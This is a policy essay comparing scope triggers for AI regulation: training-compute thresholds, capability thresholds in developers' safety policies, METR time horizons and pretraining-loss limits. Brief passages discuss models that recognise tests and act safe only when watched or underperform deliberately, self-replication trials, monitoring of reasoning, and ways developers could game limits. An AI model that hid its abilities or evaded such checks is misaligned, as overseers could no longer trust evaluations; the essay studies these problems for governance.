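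An inspector checking for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to look for about 32,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 40 percent of rated speed. A site that size is hard to hide, since it draws tens of megawatts. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> would need only about 3,250 chips, and plenty of commercial data centres have that many. So a treaty with the lower threshold would cover more models but be much harder to verify.

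A model's weights don't reveal how many tokens it was trained on, so officials depend on the developer's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing regimes rely on self-reported figures. Under a treaty between rivals, someone would have to check those figures against the chips.

### The legal thresholds

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept using the number.

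| Law | Applies from | Training compute | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025 | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | The provider can try to rebut the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties |
| South Korea, AI Framework Act | January 2026 | At least 10<sup>26</sup> | State-of-the-art technology and severe potential impact |
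| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations meets this test. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but unless that argument succeeds, it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

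The Commission can also designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup>, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. An annex lists the criteria, which include the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

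Article 51 also lets the Commission change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can do this without new legislation, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the figure automatically, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it periodically.

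California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results). Every developer of a model above that threshold must publish a report when it releases the model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act combines the same compute and revenue thresholds.

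South Korea's AI Act defines its scope in two ways. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes the Act's "high-impact" AI, which depends on sector, use and risk to people, from its "high-performance" AI, which depends partly on compute. The Act can therefore cover a hospital's diagnostic tool because of its purpose and a large general-purpose model because of how its developer made it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the Act's safety duties include managing risk throughout a system's life and responding to accidents, and the science minister can order a company in breach to stop or correct the violation.

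Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty middle powers and found that only the European Union and South Korea pair a definition of general-purpose AI with a numerical trigger, and that the two triggers differ. A model trained with between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations is classed as posing systemic risk under European law but falls below the Korean trigger. A new model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would be in that position.

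Agreeing on one compute threshold would not quite close the gap between Europe and South Korea. In Europe, a model that exceeds the threshold is covered unless the provider rebuts the presumption. In South Korea, the model must also meet two other conditions. A model that passed both thresholds in 2026 but had fallen far behind the best models by 2029 could drop out of the Korean class while the European presumption still applied. But a number gives negotiators something definite to align. Schwab and colleagues observe that fifteen other jurisdictions define scope by written description or by the type of content a model produces, and fifteen descriptions are much harder to align.

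### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding better training methods, model designs and data, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast, using a simple model:

capability score = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k from the Llama families is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep the score constant while b rises, ln(C) must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of e<sup>1.77</sup>, or about six, each year.

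Suppose a capability costs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. After t years it costs 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>t</sup>, which reaches 10<sup>25</sup> when 6<sup>t</sup> = 10:

t = ln(10) ÷ ln(6) = 2.303 ÷ 1.792 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

After two years the cost is down to 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 70B.

The estimate is rough, mainly because k is uncertain. Each Llama family gives a different value, and the rate of progress changes with it:

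| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 20 months |
| First Llama | 5-fold | 17 months |
| Average of the three families | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year in the compute a capability requires. At the fastest rate, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need only 10<sup>25</sup> seven months later. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) also found a fall, though a much slower one. The compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold in seven years. At that pace a tenfold fall takes about four and a half years, which is still too fast for a fixed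 number in a treaty.

Some of these gains depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help a great deal in large runs but hardly at all in small ones. A method that makes a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations far more efficient may do less for one of 10<sup>24</sup>. The 15-month figure is based on the assumption that the benefit is the same at every size, so it may overstate how quickly small developers catch up.

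Even so, the central estimate implies that a compute threshold could become outdated before it can be amended. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 56 in 27 months, the time between the Salisbury attack and the new chemical schedules.

New figures from Anthropic suggest that the American thresholds are already too high to cover many of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post mostly about pretraining loss, Kaplan (2026) discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and many used considerably fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, adds Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup>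 operations in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research.

A Claude model below that compute threshold isn't a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, so the law wouldn't require Anthropic to publish a safety report on it, though Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway.

The disclosure covers only "most" of the year's models, and a commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, guesses that the largest ones, such as Fable 5, used more. According to the same thread, Anthropic clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the low figures don't come from leaving out the later stages of training. backslashN calls the low figures really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because a country could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

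*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, including some that are no longer remarkable. It also misses a growing number of dangerous capabilities that become possible below it.

Some proposals would raise the compute threshold and others would lower it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold that should rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10<sup>25</sup>, according to 机器之心. Raising the threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small, while lowering it keeps a given level of danger in scope. If a charter lets a committee revise the threshold, it has to specify which of these goals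 the committee should pursue, or the same disagreement will recur at every revision.

One way to correct the drift, in theory, is to adjust the operation count for better methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, discusses such a measure, called "effective compute". If this year's methods were six times as efficient as those of a base year, a run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would count as 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The measure is hard to apply in practice because of the secrecy about algorithms that Trager and colleagues describe, and an estimate with a range of 1 to 50 is too uncertain to be the basis for a legal duty. A committee that lowers the raw threshold every year would get much of the benefit with far less dispute.

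### What the count leaves out

The 6ND formula covers pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and can add a lot of capability with little compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, using about 147,000 more chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of what V3 had taken. R1 was far better at mathematics and programming, but a regulator who tracked only total compute would have seen almost no change. California's definition includes reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the EU Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A treaty should count all of these too, since developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did for R1.

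Computation at the time of use is a bigger omission. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were assuming capability comes from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU Act nor the revoked American order imposes any duty based on computation at the time of use.

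By a rough calculation, running a model many times on the same problem can take far less compute than training it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A million attempts would take 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, less than a four-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 70B. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check which answer works, as with finding a flaw in software, and they won't make a weak model good at everything.

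Counting the computation used in running a model as well would not easily fix this. A developer doesn't know in advance how long its customers will run a model, and a popular chatbot would pass any limit just by answering homework questions. An institution could instead require developers to test a model with generous computing time before release, but that rule would govern how to examine a model that the trigger has already brought into scope.

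Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's answers, which can give it abilities that took far more compute to create. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to retrain a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. The result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. Alibaba had trained the original on up to 18 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives at most 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the retraining added very little. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their sixfold estimate of efficiency gains because compute from outside the final training run distorts the relationship between training compute and performance.

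A rule can cover a distilled model based on the model it came from. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This works when a company distils its own model, but a foreign rival can also distil that model by sending it millions of questions through ordinary accounts. The original developer may not know this has happened, and the rival won't volunteer the information.

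Specialised models can be dangerous at a scale where a general-purpose model would be unremarkable. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic code. That comes to 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants as a precaution, but none of the compute thresholds in the laws above would have required them to consider doing so.

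Biden's order dealt with this by setting a second threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2's training compute was more than twenty times that threshold. But the second threshold is partly a hazard mandate, so it covers only a danger that someone foresaw. The alternative, a single low threshold for every field, would cover a great many harmless models.

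Ansari also reports four ways, identified by other researchers, that a developer can deliberately stay below a training threshold. It can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model it already has, or use extra compute when the model runs. Better drafting can partly address the first three, since a rule can add up the compute behind every component. Such a rule would not cover the last, which involves no extra training.

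### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms, but argue that compute should decide only which models to examine. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler treat it as an initial filter, so that models above the threshold are examined more closely and the findings determine what the developer has to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so there is almost no burden on everyone else.

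Experts already disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play in 2024, when Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements to 166 specialists from universities, companies, governments and civil society (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Some respondents valued compute thresholds as easy to measure and open to outside checks, while others thought developers could game them and progress would soon make them outdated. But they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they may have nudged respondents towards thresholds in general by never asking outright whether thresholds were appropriate.

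The filter argument is a good answer to complaints about over-inclusion, because the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to undergo an unnecessary examination. It is a much weaker answer to under-inclusion, because a model below the line is never examined. Kaplan's figures are evidence of that problem. A filter should therefore sit well below the level at which anyone expects danger, and the first examination should require little effort, perhaps a short declaration and a standard set of tests.

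The European design partly does this, with a lower threshold and a power to designate models that fall below it. An international institution would find that power harder to use, because its designations would meet the same suspicion as "is informed" letters and the criteria in the EU annex leave a lot of room for judgement. A designation might be easier to defend if it followed published test results, but the members would have to trust the tests.

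### Putting the threshold on the company

Some of these difficulties come from treating each model separately. A laboratory may train dozens of versions, distil some from others and use its best one only internally, so it isn't always clear which run to count. The alternative is to regulate how companies large enough to be at the frontier develop and use AI in general. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and suggested yearly spending on AI research and development as one possible test for deciding which companies to cover.

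California and New York already do part of this. Their revenue test exempts a university or start-up from the heaviest duties, even if it trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A revenue test would also make it easier to lower the compute threshold. A law with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations alone would cover many modest developers. If it also required $500 million in revenue, it would cover few companies beyond those already in scope, but far more of their models than are covered now. Anthropic's request applies to large developers, so it has this combined form.

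A company's total compute could also serve as the trigger. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing in chip-hours and record what each job was for. Auditors could then check how much of it goes into making models more capable. In one of their illustrations, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent under a slowdown agreement. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. An appendix covers how to confine such rules to frontier companies.

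A threshold on total compute would suit what Kaplan describes. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use enormous amounts of it on experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. A company can stay under 10<sup>26</sup> operations in every run and still need a vast number of chips. Inspectors would also have an easier job, since they could count chips instead of reconstructing a particular model's history. But the company would have to show outsiders what its researchers spend their time on, and a government that regards its leading laboratory as a strategic asset would be reluctant to agree to that.

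Revenue is a poor test for an international body to use. The AI company Safe Superintelligence had no product on sale when investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. A state laboratory may never have any revenue, and its budget may be secret. A threshold based on spending or total compute would cover both kinds of developer, provided members report the figures honestly. Neither threshold would cover a small group that downloads a published model and retrains it for a few thousand dollars. A treaty that relied on company thresholds would have to address that danger when the original developer decides whether to publish the weights.

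## Measured capability as the trigger

An institution could also test directly what a model can do, as leading developers already do under their own policies. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve included capability thresholds, at which the company promises to strengthen its safeguards or stop.

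Regulators have started to build on these thresholds. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. In both places, a compute figure largely determines which developers have these duties, and the developers choose the capability levels themselves. This is consistent with the Oxford and OECD survey by Schuett and colleagues, whose respondents didn't want risk to be judged by compute alone.

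### From a threat to a safeguard

To set a biology threshold, a developer starts with a threat scenario, such as someone with modest training making and releasing a known pathogen. It then specifies how much help from a model would be too much. Anthropic's 2025 policy set this level at the ability to "significantly help" people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and deploy biological weapons.

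Measuring how much a model helps requires a baseline. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so a new model can't look harmless just because last year's model gave almost as much help. A treaty would need a fixed baseline for the same reason.

The next step is to evaluate the model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical report on a model from April 2026, lists several kinds of biological test. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, one group does a task with the model and another does it without, and the uplift is the difference between their results. Uplift trials come closest to testing what the threshold describes, but they are slow. Volunteers also can't be asked to build a weapon, so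 they do a substitute task, such as writing a laboratory protocol.

The testers also have to get the model's best work out of it, which evaluators call elicitation. Otherwise, a low score may reflect only poor prompts or too few tools. METR found a commitment to elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies.

Because tests are imperfect, a cautious developer acts before it is sure that a model has crossed the capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training build weapons. This safety margin shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A treaty that required developers to show that a model is below the threshold would cover many more models than one that required inspectors to show that it is above.

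The final step is the safeguard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, describes what the company promises at each threshold regardless of what competitors do. For chemical and biological weapons, it will keep at least the protections it gave Opus 4, which include automatic filters, limits on access and security controls. For automated AI research, it promises only to pursue the relevant goals listed in a public roadmap. The second promise would be little use in a treaty, because an inspector could not easily tell whether a company had broken it.

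### Thresholds written hazard by hazard

METR's comparison of the twelve policies shows that companies have written separate capability thresholds for different hazards, although in principle a capability threshold does not depend on domains.

| Hazard | Policies that cover it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons, often with nuclear and radiological ones | 11 | All but Cohere |
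| Cyberattacks | 11 | All but Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control or dangerous autonomy | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |

Capability thresholds refer to specific hazards mostly because of how testing works. Nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general, so the developer has to specify a hazard to test for. An institution with capability thresholds would therefore also have something like a hazard mandate. Its trigger would still differ from that of a biological weapons treaty, because its duties would begin when a model gained an ability, before anyone misused it.

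The members would have to negotiate the list of hazards, and developers haven't settled their own lists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, thezvi objects that the company leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. Yet Anthropic says Mythos 5, one of the models the Commerce Department blocked in June 2026, is the most capable it has evaluated on cyber tasks. States with large hacking programmes might have their own reasons to leave cyber risks off the list.

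Automated AI research differs from the other capabilities because its harm is indirect. A model that speeds up AI development could lead to dangerous abilities of any kind before anyone has prepared for them. *Autonomy Threat Models*, by hugobowne, gives the two tests in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. A model met the threshold if it could replace the company's entire set of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second test is hard to apply because extra research work has diminishing returns, so researchers who get four times as much done may not even double the field's pace.

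### The biological threshold that Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic training, as in the example above, and CB-2 covers new weapons and more capable groups.

*CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, says that Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 and describes it as giving specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time. CB-2's wording at the time concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". On a literal reading, the model arguably met that threshold in April 2026, because saving a team's experts substantial time helps the team, but Anthropic judged that it didn't.

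In May Anthropic rewrote CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that, to meet the threshold, a model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification and says in the policy's change log that the new text better tracks "the threat model of concern". That reasoning has some merit, because a search engine also saves experts time, and a threshold that any good research tool meets isn't much use. But the new threshold is harder to meet. Thezvi objects that it covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model could help make a new weapon.

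In its next judgement, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Under the old wording, that finding would have been hard to reconcile with deciding that the model did not cross the threshold.

hugobowne notes in *Section 2* that Mythos Preview also got close to the top score on many concrete evaluations, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low depended on judgement. Anthropic had already changed its policy in February to put less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may well be a better way to think about risk, but a treaty needs a yes-or-no answer because states have to decide whether to inspect a model.

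Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. No treaty body could revise its rules that fast, and new evidence about risk is a good reason to revise them. But the same company wrote the threshold, tested the model, judged the result and stood to gain from the release. In an international institution, the people who set a threshold should not also decide whether a particular model has met it, and a change to the threshold should not apply to a model already under examination.

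### Measuring autonomy in hours

For autonomy, METR has something closer to a ruler. It gives AI agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it would be expected to complete half the time. METR fits a curve to the results, which can take this form:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>k</sup>)

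where P is the chance of success, t is how long a person needs, h is the time horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If k is 1, the agent succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on two-thirds of tasks half as long.

A treaty could require inspection of every model with a horizon above, say, 40 hours, but nobody could have measured that reliably with METR's tasks as they stood in spring 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gained a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable when an early version of Mythos Preview was added in May. In March, METR (2026) had explained that there were only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The margin of error was often a factor of two in both directions, so a model measured at 16 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 8 to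 32 hours.

According to the March analysis, reasonable alternative curves also lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

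So METR's data are good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence of where any one model stands, which is what a scope rule needs. METR's original plot of March 2025 showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a four-month doubling time, which applies only to models from 2024 on. The range from 8 to 32 hours is two doublings, so two honest inspectors could disagree about when models crossed the threshold by eight months at the faster pace and fourteen at the slower one.

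The number also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models' visual perception was poor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A treaty that set a threshold in hours would also have to specify the tasks, which would again come from particular domains.

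METR enlarged its test suite in November. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

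Those results help explain why a high score on long programming tasks need not mean that a model can run a research programme. Testing research ability is also more expensive, because a computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good. Those people may also disagree.

### Opposite verdicts and models that recognise tests

Competent testers can reach very different conclusions about whether the same models can self-replicate. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90 percent. They concluded that AI had crossed a red line. The following July, Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed the same models and put them below its own red line for self-replication.

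Both verdicts can be right, because "self-replication" covers very different tasks. Copying files on a machine that already holds the weights is routine for a programmer. METR's description of autonomous replication includes spreading across servers, managing one's own deployment and earning the money to keep running. If a treaty prohibited "self-replicating AI" without defining it, one laboratory's report would support banning a model and the other's would support releasing it. The treaty would have to specify the starting conditions, the tools the model gets and what counts as a copy.

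Even an agreed test can fail if the model recognises it, and Bengio and colleagues found that this problem is growing. A model that behaves carefully only when tested will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately does badly will look less capable than it is. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to get better at noticing both tests and training. An evaluation that works on this year's models may not work on next year's, even if the questions are still hard enough.

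### Pretraining loss as a single number

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure in November that avoids several of these problems. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Developers measure it on text that they kept out of the training data:

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × [ln(p<sub>1</sub>) + ln(p<sub>2</sub>) + … + ln(p<sub>n</sub>)]

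Here n is the number of tokens and p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. If a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to three successive tokens, the loss is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609) ÷ 3, or about 0.80. A better model would give the right tokens higher probabilities, so its loss would be lower.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

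Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI use intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, and that surprising new abilities mainly emerge as prediction improves. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, a model is about as uncertain about each token as someone guessing a fair coin toss, which has an entropy of ln(2), or about 0.693. Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them.

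He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Perplexity isn't tied to a particular hazard, so a scope rule based on it could cover a model that is dangerous in a way nobody has listed. It also fixes the worst fault of training compute. When a developer finds a more efficient method, perplexity falls, but a compute count misses the improvement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who calls perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right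 measure. An inspector could also check perplexity by running the model on fresh text, without relying on the developer's training records.

But the number doesn't measure what a model at that level can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to Pachocki's graph by pointing out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. So there is little justification beyond extrapolation for setting the limit at 0.70 or any other value.

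### The fall since early 2026

OpenAI released the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

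A limit would therefore need frequent attention. A developer's models would take about eleven months to pass through Pachocki's 0.02-wide window at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 down to 0.70 would take less than fourteen months instead of eight years.

It isn't clear what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep line may reflect catching up rather than a lasting trend. Thezvi adds that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

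More awkwardly for the proposal, two broad measures of capability, METR's own index and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, show no similar break. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens to reason. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. This hypothesis would explain why loss and benchmark results changed at different rates for several years.

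### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in the same post that disclosed the company's modest training compute. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on a capability index called AECI.

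| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3's loss is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

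The history of OpenAI's models supports the same conclusion. Thezvi observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models. A loss limit that GPT-4 narrowly met would probably have allowed most of the decade's progress so far.

Kaplan also warns that a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic would prefer to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The three measures would together cover more than a single number does, but each would need its own agreed test and is harder to measure than loss.

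### Tokenizers, gaming and unused progress

Companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 900. A model whose tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one whose tokenizer cuts it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window.

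Inspectors could fix this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens, and using the same text for everyone. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. In the meantime, the companies' published numbers are a poor basis for comparison because each company measured loss on its own code. Kaplan says only the slopes are comparable.

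Gaming is harder to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z and so gives it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test makes the loss infinite, however capable the model is. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one unless they could read the training code and data and retrain the model to bring out any abilities the developer had hidden.

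Even a company acting in good faith might train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, which would make it unclear what the ordinary loss measured. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives. That seems right for accidental gaming, but a company trying to stay under a limit would be gaming it deliberately.

A company under a loss limit can't train a better model, but it can still discover better methods and hold them in reserve. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal those methods, or that the company could catch up very quickly once the limit ended. Compute would have a similar problem, since a company that had to move its chips to other work could move them back.

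Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless think the limit would help. They argue that delay has value even if some of the lost ground is made up later, and that a first standard could be improved as people found ways around it. They think the proposal is incomplete without reinforcement learning but not harmful, unless it crowds out something better. They do find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would also like a limit on new pretraining algorithms. Pachocki didn't name a third party to apply the rules, and they would like one.

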